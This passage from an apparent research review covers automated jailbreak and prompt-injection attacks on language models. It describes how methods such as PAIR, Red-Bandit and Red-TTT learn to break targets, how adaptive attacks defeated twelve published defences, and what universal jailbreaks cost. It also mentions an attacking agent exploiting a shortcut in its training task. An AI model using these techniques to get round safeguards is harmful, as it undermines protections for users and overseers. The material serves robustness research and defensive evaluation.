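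The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 on the training task when it started with the full library, and 2.12 when it started with only GCG. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. A lower loss means the target model is more likely to produce the required tokens. Both agents had internet access in the GCG-only runs, and Claude found one of the missing methods online. Even with the full library, the agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas.

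The ablation measured loss on the training task rather than success on Meta-SecAlign-70B, and a lower loss does not always mean more success. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut in the training task, starting the search with a string that already contained the required tokens. This version had a lower loss than Claude's best algorithm, but it did worse on Meta-SecAlign-70B than the best earlier method.

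## How much does an attacker gain by learning from a few attempts on a new model?

An attacker trained on other models can break a new one, but it usually does better after practising on the new model itself. In Yin's prompt-injection experiment, further training on Muse-Spark-1.2 more than doubled the attacker's success rate. Other methods try to learn from far fewer of the new model's replies, often during the attack.

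The simplest place for an attacker to keep what it learns is its context, the text a language model takes as input, but the attacker loses this when the attack ends. It can also save what worked in a library for later attacks, or a training program can use the target's replies to adjust the attacker's weights.

### Feedback in the attacker's context

PAIR and TAP, two methods from 2023, keep all their feedback in the attacking model's context. In PAIR, the attacking model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge model scores the reply from 1 to 10. The attacking model reads its earlier prompts with their replies and scores, then writes a revised prompt. TAP follows several lines of revision at once and drops the weak ones.

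These methods never change the attacker's weights, so the gain depends on how much the attacker can learn from its own failures. In Metis, Zhou and colleagues have the attacker keep an explicit hypothesis about how the target defends itself and revise it after each reply. Their attacker was DeepSeek-R1, a capable reasoning model, and detailed feedback nearly doubled its success against Claude 3.7.

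A weaker attacker seems to gain much less. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a Qwen model with 7 billion weights as the attacker and allowed 120 attempts at each request. Averaged over four targets and three versions of the attacker, PAIR succeeded on 14% of requests and TAP on 15%, while independent attempts without feedback succeeded on 56%. One likely reason is that revised prompts resemble the originals, so a search that starts with a poor idea can use all its attempts on variations of it.

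### A library of what worked

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) stores attack strategies instead of single prompts. A language model reads records of past attacks, describes the strategies that helped and adds them to a library, which the attacker consults when it writes new prompts. On a new target, the user can either freeze the library or let it keep growing. The paper reports that a frozen library was highly effective on different targets. That is evidence that strategies transfer, but measuring the gain from learning requires comparing the frozen and growing libraries on the same target.

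In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) separated these effects more cleanly. They trained ten small add-ons for one attacking model, each specialised in a different style of prompt, such as role play or slang. The training never involved the target. During an attack, a selection rule chooses a style for each attempt and records whether it worked, so the attacker learns only which styles work on the target.

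Choosing which attack style to try next is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds. Someone who plays only the machine that has paid best so far may miss a better one, but testing them all wastes money. One selection rule in Red-Bandit picks the most successful style so far 90% of the time and a random style otherwise. The other picks the style with the highest plausible success rate, so it favours styles it has seldom tried.

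Ziakas and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately on Llama 3.1 8B. They allowed one attempt per request, so the selection rule could help only by carrying information from one request to the next.

| | Styles chosen at random | Styles chosen by learning |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without advance training | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Attacker with advance training | 55.8% | 58.7% |

Learning which styles to use added 12.4 percentage points for the untrained attacker but only 2.9 for the trained one. Ziakas and colleagues conclude that both parts contribute substantially. But the percentages match a test set of 104 requests, so the 2.9 points amount to three requests. The judge also only looked for refusal phrases. This test shows little benefit from learning about the target once the attacker had been trained in advance.

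With ten attempts per request, Red-Bandit did better than attackers that relied on transfer alone. On GPT-4o, its second selection rule succeeded on 29.8% of requests with one attempt, compared with 48.2% for the best transferred attacker. With ten attempts, it succeeded on 93.3%, compared with 82.4%. Some of that improvement may come from variety, since ten prompts in different styles are more likely to include one that works than ten similar ones. A fair control would choose ten styles at random, but the study compared learned and random choice only for single attempts.

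Ziakas and colleagues also suggest using the chosen styles to diagnose a model's weaknesses, but the two selection rules often chose different styles. On GPT-3.5, one rule used a single style for 71% of its attempts, and the other used that style for 10%. If several styles work, a rule that favours the best one so far may keep using whichever succeeds first.

Even a very small library of successful jailbreaks can be useful. In *Jailbreaking Qoder's Cyber Safeguards*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agent Qoder for FAR.AI, using recent Qwen, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Kimi models. They first jailbroke six tasks by hand, one for each type of cyberattack in the test. The attack then reused one of these successes for each new request. Between 27 and 30 of the 30 harmful requests succeeded on each model.

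The attack chose which earlier success to reuse based on the new request, not the target's replies, so it was not learning about the model. The result shows that an attacker may need to learn little when several models share a weakness. This finding may not hold for models with stronger safeguards. All four model families come from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, which had already released a model that Struppek and colleagues broke with a public jailbreak.

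### Changing the attacker's weights during the attack

Red-TTT (short for test-time training) trains the attacker during the attack. For each harmful request, it divides the 120 attempts into 15 rounds of eight. In each round, the attacker writes eight prompts, the target replies, and a scoring program rates the replies. One training step then adjusts an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the attacker, before the next round. The attacker's original weights stay fixed.

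Red-TTT uses a graded score that gives a partly helpful reply more credit than a flat refusal, so the attacker can learn even from a round with no successes. It also keeps the best attempts from earlier rounds in the training data, so that the attacker doesn't lose a good approach by chance.

Ordinary training tries to raise the average score, but an attacker with 120 attempts needs only one success. Red-TTT therefore gives the best attempts most of the weight. If attempt *i* has score *r*ᵢ, its weight is

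*w*ᵢ = exp(β*r*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β*r*ⱼ)

Training reinforces an attempt if its weight is above average and discourages it otherwise. The number β controls how strongly the best attempt dominates, and it rises each round.

Suppose one of eight attempts scores 1, another scores 0.5 and the other six score 0. The average weight is always 1/8, or 0.125, and training reinforces attempts with weights above that. When β is 0.5, the top two attempts have weights of 0.18 and 0.14, so training reinforces both. When β is 4, their weights are 0.80 and 0.11, so training reinforces only the best. Because β is lower in early rounds, they encourage any promising attempt, while later rounds concentrate on what has worked best.

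### Separating learning from extra attempts

To measure the effect of learning alone, Hu and colleagues compared each attacker with a frozen copy that had the same instructions and the same 120 attempts but no training steps. The adapter has no effect until the first training step, so the two start identical. Any later difference beyond chance must come from training.

With one attempt, the attackers succeeded on an average of 8.5% of requests. With 120 attempts, the frozen attackers reached 55.9% and the learning attackers reached 72.4%. Extra attempts added about 47 percentage points, and learning added about 16 more.

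The table shows the success rates of the frozen and learning attackers on 200 HarmBench requests. The untrained attacker was an ordinary Qwen model asked to write attacks. The rewriting method disguises requests in several steps. The attacker trained in advance was Jailbreak-R1, from Guo and colleagues.

| Target | Untrained attacker | Rewriting method | Attacker trained in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
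| Llama 3 8B | 49.0% → 66.0% | 77.0% → 86.0% | 64.5% → 77.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.5% → 47.5% | 54.0% → 72.0% | 47.0% → 70.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.0% → 71.5% | 86.0% → 95.0% | 75.5% → 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.0% → 44.0% | 56.0% → 70.5% | 58.5% → 76.5% |

In Red-TTT, learning helped in all 12 comparisons. Unlike in Red-Bandit, it helped an attacker trained in advance (by 17.6 points on average) nearly as much as an untrained one (19.1 points). This may be because Red-TTT can change how the attacker writes, while Red-Bandit can only choose among ten fixed styles. The untrained attacker that learned did about as well as the frozen one trained in advance on the first three targets, but clearly worse on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

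Hu and colleagues also found that the learning attacker succeeded on 23% to 69% of the requests on which the frozen attacker had failed 120 times. These figures overstate the effect of learning, because a second run of the frozen attacker would probably succeed on some of them by luck. One request to GPT-4.1-mini illustrates the effect better. The attacker succeeded 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 4 times in the first eight rounds, so it repeated and improved on its first success instead of relying on luck again.

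The control matches the number of attack attempts but not the total number of calls to the target. Red-TTT also asks the target to rate its own replies for part of the graded score, which could roughly double the calls. An attacker with a limit on all calls would therefore have fewer attempts. But extra attempts are a poor substitute for learning, at least on Llama 3 8B, where the frozen, untrained attacker needed about 17 times as many to match the learning one. Hu and colleagues ran this test on only that model and warn that the figure may not apply to others.

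### How solid the gain is

Most of the gain depends on getting several design choices right. Hu and colleagues changed one part at a time for the untrained attacker on Llama 3 8B, where the full method scored 66.0% and the frozen control 49.0%. Success fell to 50.0% with GRPO's usual weighting of attempts and to 46.0% without the earlier successes in the training data. Dividing the budget into three large rounds gave 46.0%, and 30 small ones gave 50.0%. So simply adding training to an attack may achieve nothing. But the full method used the same settings for all 12 comparisons, so its success doesn't come from tuning it for each target.

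The method needs an attacker whose weights the user can change. Hu and colleagues describe the training steps as lightweight but give no figures for computing time or cost. The attacker, a model with 7 billion weights, gets 15 small updates for each request and then starts again for the next one.

A bigger concern is that the classifier that decided whether an attack had succeeded also supplied part of the training score, so the attacker may have learned to produce replies that the classifier wrongly labelled harmful. To check this, Hu and colleagues had a Gemini model that had played no part in the training judge the untrained attacker's final results. It judged them once by the classifier's criteria and once by stricter criteria, which required the reply to be useful.

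| Target | Original classifier | Gemini, same criteria | Gemini, stricter criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49.0% → 66.0% | 37.5% → 45.5% | 25.5% → 31.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.5% → 47.5% | 3.5% → 7.5% | 2.5% → 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.0% → 71.5% | 36.5% → 49.5% | 26.5% → 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.0% → 44.0% | 23.5% → 35.5% | 17.5% → 27.5% |

The learning attacker stayed ahead on every target, but its average lead fell from 19.1 percentage points to 9.3, and then to 7.5 under the stricter criteria. Its success rate was 50% higher than the frozen attacker's when scored by the original classifier and about 40% higher when scored by Gemini, so Hu and colleagues' claim that the effect does not shrink is roughly true only in relative terms. On gpt-oss-20b, most apparent successes disappeared for both attackers. Under the stricter criteria, the learning attacker succeeded on 12 of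 200 requests and the frozen one on five.

Gemini checked only one result per request, so it may have missed successes among the other attempts. Still, the original percentages are probably too high. Hu and colleagues ran this check only for the untrained attacker, so the rise from 58.5% to 76.5% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro has not been independently confirmed.

The choice of targets also limits the result. Two, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, are old, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already failed against simpler attacks. None is among the best-defended closed models. In a separate test, three input filters reduced both attackers' success on Llama 3 8B, but the learning attacker kept its lead of about 13 points.

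### What the attacker learns, and what it forgets

Some of the gain may come from the attacker learning to stop refusing, rather than learning the target's weaknesses. The untrained attacker has its own safety training, and at first it sometimes refused to write an attack. For one request, its best attempt in each of the first several rounds was a refusal, and it first succeeded in the eighth round. This probably isn't the main source of the gain, because Jailbreak-R1 had already been trained to write attacks and improved almost as much.

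After each request, Red-TTT also discards everything it has learned, because Hu and colleagues reset the adapter so that the results would reflect learning within a single attack. Testing 200 requests on one target can therefore take 24,000 attempts, with the attacker starting the last request no better informed than the first. The results show that an attacker can learn to make a particular model comply with a particular request, but not how quickly it can learn a new model's general weaknesses, which would help it with requests it had never tried.

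Hu and colleagues tested whether the finished prompts worked on other targets. Prompts learned on Llama 3 8B succeeded on 29.0% of requests on GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 24.5% for the frozen attacker's prompts. On gpt-oss-20b, both sets succeeded on 7.5%. Learning on one target therefore didn't make the prompts less transferable, but this experiment transferred only the prompts themselves. Hu and colleagues leave it to future work to apply what the adapter learns on one request to others.

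### Attackers trained to adapt quickly

An attacker could also practise adapting to new models through meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it can learn the next one from little data. Here each task would be to attack a different target model.

The clearest example comes from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. In *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019) built an attacker that makes small changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it. Without access to the classifier's weights, an attacker normally has to estimate the gradient by testing many tiny changes, which can take more than 20,000 queries for one picture. Du and colleagues trained a network to predict the gradient instead.

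Training starts with one set of weights, θ. The program makes a copy for each practice classifier and trains each copy briefly on a few examples, giving weights θᵢ. It then moves the original weights a small step towards the average of the copies:

θ ← θ + ε · mean(θᵢ − θ)

where ε sets the size of the step. Repeating this should produce a starting point from which a little training is enough for any of the practice classifiers and perhaps for a new one. When the attacker meets a new classifier, it makes a limited number of real gradient estimates and uses them to adjust its predictions.

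On one classifier that it had not practised on, the attacker needed an average of 1,583 queries per picture, about half as many as the earlier method that used the fewest. Its success rate was 94%, compared with 100% for that method. In a harder test on another classifier, where the attacker had to make the classifier give a particular wrong label, it succeeded on 54% of pictures. An earlier method reached 87% with nearly five times as many queries.

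Training on several models seems to have been important, since training on only one didn't save any queries on a different model. On pictures of handwritten digits, the attacking network used 1,103 queries per picture after training on several classifiers, 1,899 after training on only one, and 1,721 with no advance training, though without training it also succeeded less often.

*Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) applied the idea by treating each picture, rather than each classifier, as a new task. Its attacker learns to adapt quickly to a new picture, but relies on ordinary transfer from a substitute model to attack a new classifier.

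We can't infer from these results how many attempts an attacker would need against a language model. The attacker in the 2019 study could see the classifier's probability scores and change pixels by tiny amounts, whereas someone attacking a chatbot usually has only text to work with.

Meta-learning attackers for language models appear to be rare. Despite its similar name, the "meta-adaptive" method that Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) present in *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* is not an example. They trained the attacker against only one model, GPT-4o, and then used it on others without further training. During training, one language model criticised failed attacks and another used the criticisms to improve the attacker's general instructions, then reinforcement learning adjusted the attacker's weights.

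Cui's finished attacker succeeded on 81.0% of requests on GPT-4o, 78.9% on Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 82.3% on Seed 2.0. This is strong zero-shot transfer between models that accept images, but not evidence of fast adaptation. By contrast, the optimised pictures that Schaeffer and colleagues tested rarely worked on a second model. Cui's attacker writes a text prompt and a description for an image generator instead of searching for pixel patterns, so the attack relies on what the picture shows.

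Researchers could measure fast adaptation directly by training an attacker on several language models to adapt quickly, then giving it a small, fixed number of practice attempts on a new model, using requests that are not in the test. They could compare it with a copy that is not updated during practice, and with an attacker trained in the ordinary way and given the same practice. The second comparison would show whether training for adaptation made the attacker learn faster or just made it stronger from the start.

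## Do defences that pass today's tests hold against later and stronger attackers?

Many published defences have been tested only against attacks that existed when they were built. A developer can train the defence on these attacks, then show that they no longer work. A real attacker starts from the finished defence and looks for attacks it misses.

### Why a fixed test favours the defence

Fixed tests often use public collections of attacks that worked on older models, and these attacks may fail on a newer model even without a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection defences, found that a standard fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. Almost any defence tested on that model with this attack would therefore show a success rate near zero for the attacker, even if the defence did nothing.

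Defences for image classifiers had the same problem earlier. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that many of them merely hid the gradients that attack programs follow. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, and an attacker could find them by approximating the missing gradients.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke all thirteen recent defences they examined, using simpler attacks than the original papers had tried. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence. An attack is adaptive only to a particular defence, so it can be a fixed test for the next one.

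A failed attack may reveal little about a defence, even if the attack was properly adaptive. *RAISED* (2026) describes a prompt-injection defence and an attempt to train an attacker against it. The attacker received no useful feedback, so it couldn't improve. *RAISED* therefore doesn't count the failed attack as evidence of robustness, and limits its claims to fixed attacks. Yin's attacker had the same problem when trained directly on strong OpenAI models, but it broke them after first training on easier models.

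### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this kind for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates (ASRs) near zero in their original reported evaluations.

They used four kinds of attacker. The gradient attacker was GCG, which they tried on only one defence. The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that read a description of each defence and trained against it. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrote earlier attempts, guided by another model's scores, with up to 800 queries per case. The human attackers were more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

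For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand.

| Approach | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Add protective instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Train the model on example attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
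| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Add a separate filter | Protect AI | Over 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Over 90% |
| | Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Run a hidden check for injected instructions | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 95% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark, and Data Sentinel's had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Another group also broke Circuit Breakers, reaching a 100% attack success rate, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), after just three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation.

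Nasr and colleagues also compared a fixed attack with the search attack on the same prompt-injection benchmark. The table shows each attack's success rate (ASR) on two models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed → search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed → search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
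| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |

The fixed attack can't be used to compare defences on GPT-5 Mini, because it never works there even when the model has no defence. On Gemini, MELON and PIGuard look perfect against the fixed attack, but the search attack breaks both in most cases.

Some defences still helped against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting add no robustness, but Spotlighting cut the search attack's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because results varied a lot between runs and the researchers ran the search only once per case. PIGuard helped on both models, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

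The human attackers did even better than the search. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 cases that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the humans because it sets a crowd against a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

Most human attempts failed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. These rates aren't a controlled comparison, because people chose how often to try, but they show how a defence can stop nearly every attempt and still fail against a large group of attackers.

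Some defences don't rely on a model recognising an attack. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, which fix an AI agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material. Hidden instructions can't change a fixed plan, so the attack would have failed by design in most of the study's cases. But many useful tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it reads.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also found a defence that held. It tested nine configurations against an attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model and adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. But when program code checked the replies before the user saw them, no secret leaked in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check works for a secret because a developer can specify it exactly. It would be much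 harder to write one for harmful advice, which can take many forms.

These system-level defences may have weaknesses that nobody has looked for. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most of the security claims made for them are based on fixed benchmarks. Some developers have attacked their own systems, but no independent group has yet tested the whole class with a range of adaptive attacks.

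### Are such attackers realistic?

One objection to these tests is that real attackers have less time, money and access. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* gives competing attacks the same limited number of queries, on the grounds that attackers pay for each query and risk detection if they send many suspicious ones. The search attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* could see each filter's confidence scores, which a company would normally keep private.

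More modest attacks succeed less often. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, a black-box tree search succeeded about 5% of the time on GPT-5, compared with 45.2% on the small open model Qwen3-4B. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack on each of several defences with the best adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, a large increase but much smaller than a jump from near zero to over 90%.

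Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not what resources it takes to break them. Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works and has plenty of computing power. A defence may still rely on attacks needing too much computation, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone has, while an attacker can run these attacks by renting computers for a few days.

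Many of the attacks also needed far fewer than 800 queries. The median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. These medians exclude failed searches, but the search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for jailbreaks, with 247 of a tree search's 477 successes on Claude Fable 5 coming at the first step.

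The risk of detection is a stronger objection than the cost of queries. A company that bans accounts after repeated suspicious requests might stop an attacker well before the hundredth attempt, and most of these tests don't include that protection. However, account bans can't protect an open model that the attacker runs privately.

The right query budget therefore depends on what the developer wants to learn. A small budget helps estimate how often casual attackers will succeed, while a large one shows whether a determined attacker could. The small-budget result is likely to go out of date sooner, because a better attacker may need only ten queries to do what used to take a hundred.

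### The gap between attacker and target

Attackers and targets are both improving, so the outcome may depend on which improves faster. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The attackers were 22 open models fine-tuned to write attacks without refusing. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

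They used four existing attack methods, including PAIR and TAP, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. For each pair of models, they kept the result of the most successful method. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from physics to law.

More capable models were better attackers and were also harder to break as targets. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score, but success fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's.

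To describe this pattern, Panfilov and colleagues convert each score *p* with the logit function, logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 1. The capability gap is

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and the typical relation across their targets is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Suppose the attacker scores 62%, like the best attacker in the study, and the target scores 85%. Their logits are 0.490 and 1.735, so the gap is −1.245. The formula gives logit(ASR) = 1.73 × (−1.245) − 0.79 = −2.94, which converts to an ASR of about 5%. If the two models swapped roles, the gap would be +1.245 and the ASR about 80%. Whenever the attacker and target have equal scores, the formula gives an ASR of 31%.

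The next table uses the formula to show what happens when one side improves and the other stays the same.

| Exam score of the model that changes | ASR if the attacker stays at 62% and the target changes | ASR if the target stays at 85% and the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 31% | 5% |
| 75% | 14% | 13% |
| 85% | 5% | 31% |
| 90% | 2% | 50% |

A tester who keeps using the same attacker will see its success rate fall on newer models, even if better attackers could still break all of them. A deployed model becomes easier to break as attackers improve, so its attack success rate could rise from 5% to 50% even if the model and its safeguards stay the same. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

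The last three figures in the right-hand column are extrapolations, because no attacker in the study scored above 62%. The exam scores also may not be fully comparable. The researchers ran the exam on the open models without letting them reason step by step, but took the closed models' scores from other sources. If the closed models could reason step by step, the study overstates the gap between them and the open attackers.

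The formula also leaves out safety training. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores would predict, probably because Meta had trained them heavily to refuse. The formula doesn't fit specialised attackers either, such as Yin's small prompt-injection model, because a general exam can't measure what an attacker has learned from practice.

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) show that some models attack well without special training. They told four reasoning models to jailbreak nine targets in conversations of up to ten turns. DeepSeek-R1 got a fully harmful answer from at least one target for 90% of the 70 requests, while Qwen3 235B did so for only 12.9%. Qwen often revealed its plan to the target, or switched from attempting the jailbreak to trying to prevent it. A capable model can therefore be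 a poor attacker if nobody has adapted it to the job.

Hagendorff and colleagues' figure of 97% counts a request as successful if the attack worked for any of the 36 pairs of attacker and target models, so it is not the success rate of a typical pair. Targets varied widely in how well they resisted. At least one attacker got a fully harmful answer from DeepSeek-V3 for 90% of requests, but from Claude 4 Sonnet for only 2.9%. The paper warns of an "alignment regression", in which each new generation of models can weaken the safeguards of earlier ones.

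### Four generations of Gemini on both sides

A more recent experiment tested both changes directly. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used four Gemini models as both attackers and targets. In each attack, 16 copies of the attacking model worked in teams and shared notes on what had succeeded. They tried to make an AI agent perform an action unrelated to its task in each of 100 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which they succeeded within 150 queries.

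| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

An attacker based on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 83% of scenarios against its own model but never against Gemini 4 Argon. A tester with only the three Flash models would have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attack completely. When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, it succeeded against itself in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within the full budget of 320.

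The older targets show the opposite effect. Gemini 3.7 Flash looked fairly robust against attackers from its own generation, but the newest attacker raised the success rate from 18% to 69%, even though the target had not changed.

These results also show that the capability gap doesn't fully determine whether an attack succeeds. When the attacker and target were the same model, success ranged from 83% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 13% for Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the formula for jailbreaks would give the same rate for every model. Every Gemini attacker succeeded in at least 91% of scenarios against each of three capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). A developer's work on safeguards therefore seems to matter a great deal, and general ability doesn't replace it.

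The percentages don't estimate the risk to ordinary Gemini users. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections outside the model and used mostly harmless goals, which a model may be less likely to resist than an obvious theft. In a separate test, they used a benchmark with malicious goals and left Gemini 3.6 Flash's usual protections on. An attacker based on GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries.

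### Better people or better programs

Panfilov and colleagues predict that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them, although people can invent new approaches and so might seem a safer standard than any one attacking model. Their forecast treats a human attacker as a model with an exam score of 89.8%, which is a crude stand-in for someone who can learn from each success and apply the lesson to the next model.

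Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from a public human competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The attackers wrote those attacks for other models, so the result shows that old human attacks transfer poorly. It doesn't confirm the forecast, because people may still be able to write new attacks that work.

A defence can also withstand human testers but fail against an automated attack. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in February 2026 that an automated attack succeeded against a classifier defence that had allowed only one full success in over 3,700 hours of human testing. Attack programs may improve faster than human testers, especially now that AI agents can improve the underlying algorithms, as in *Claudini*.

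Testers often can't use the best existing attackers on a new model. Kurakin and colleagues found that researchers rarely release the code or trained models behind adaptive attacks, because they fear misuse. The only openly available attacker they could run succeeded in 2 of the 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash, while their own succeeded in 6. Withholding attackers may prevent some harm, but it leaves independent testers with older or weaker ones, which makes new defences look stronger than they are.

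## How much time and money does it take to break a newly released model?

An attack success rate (ASR) measures how often attacks work, but someone planning serious harm mainly needs one attack that keeps working. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers a family of models released in July, explains that help with a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and that finding a new jailbreak for each one would quickly increase the attacker's effort and make the help worse. A universal jailbreak can be reused across exchanges, so the effort needed to find the first universal jailbreak is a better guide to a deployed system's protection than its ASR.

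Suppose testers try 100 attacks on each of 50 harmful requests, and 50 of the 5,000 attempts succeed. The attack success rate (ASR) is 1%. On one system, the successes might come from dozens of attacks, none of which works on more than two requests. On another, a single attack might work on all 50 requests while the other 99 never work. The second system is much more dangerous, because an attacker trying the attacks in random order would find the universal one after about 50 tries on average.

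Measures of effort are also incomplete. A figure in expert hours doesn't include the years the expert spent learning or the attacks they already knew. Testers may have information that an attacker would lack, and they don't have to worry about the company banning their accounts. When testers find no universal jailbreak, they learn only that finding the first one takes more effort than they spent.

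### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's trends report of December 2025 compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than 7 hours on the later one, a roughly 40-fold increase.

The expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness to break the earlier system, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. Much of the increase in time therefore came from having to invent an attack instead of reusing one. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack.

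One pair of systems can't establish a trend, and AISI doesn't name the two or say whether the same company made them. Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended domains. In his December 2025 talk, Davies said that breaking a model took about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

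AISI says protection differs between domains because some filters cover only one kind of misuse, and because companies can more easily block topics that have few legitimate uses. Protection can also vary within a domain, since some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In AISI's comparison, models' scores on a science exam accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks from a public competition. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work companies put into their safeguards. Even the best-defended systems had universal jailbreaks, and the answers these jailbreaks produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

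### The price of a random search

FAR.AI estimated the effort in dollars instead of hours. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested leading models from four companies for *AI Security Leaderboard*, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of these five domains.

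Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources. They expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well, because companies patch them, but thought the underlying techniques would still be useful. The components can form more than 100 million combinations. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 assembled by one experienced tester.

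Each attack was first tried on eight requests per domain to save money. An attack that succeeded on at least half of a domain's eight requests was then tried on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on half of those, on the full set of 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average spending per universal jailbreak, random search | Second cost estimate, by domain (except biology) |
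|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000, if one exists | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000, if one exists | Over $14,200, if one exists |

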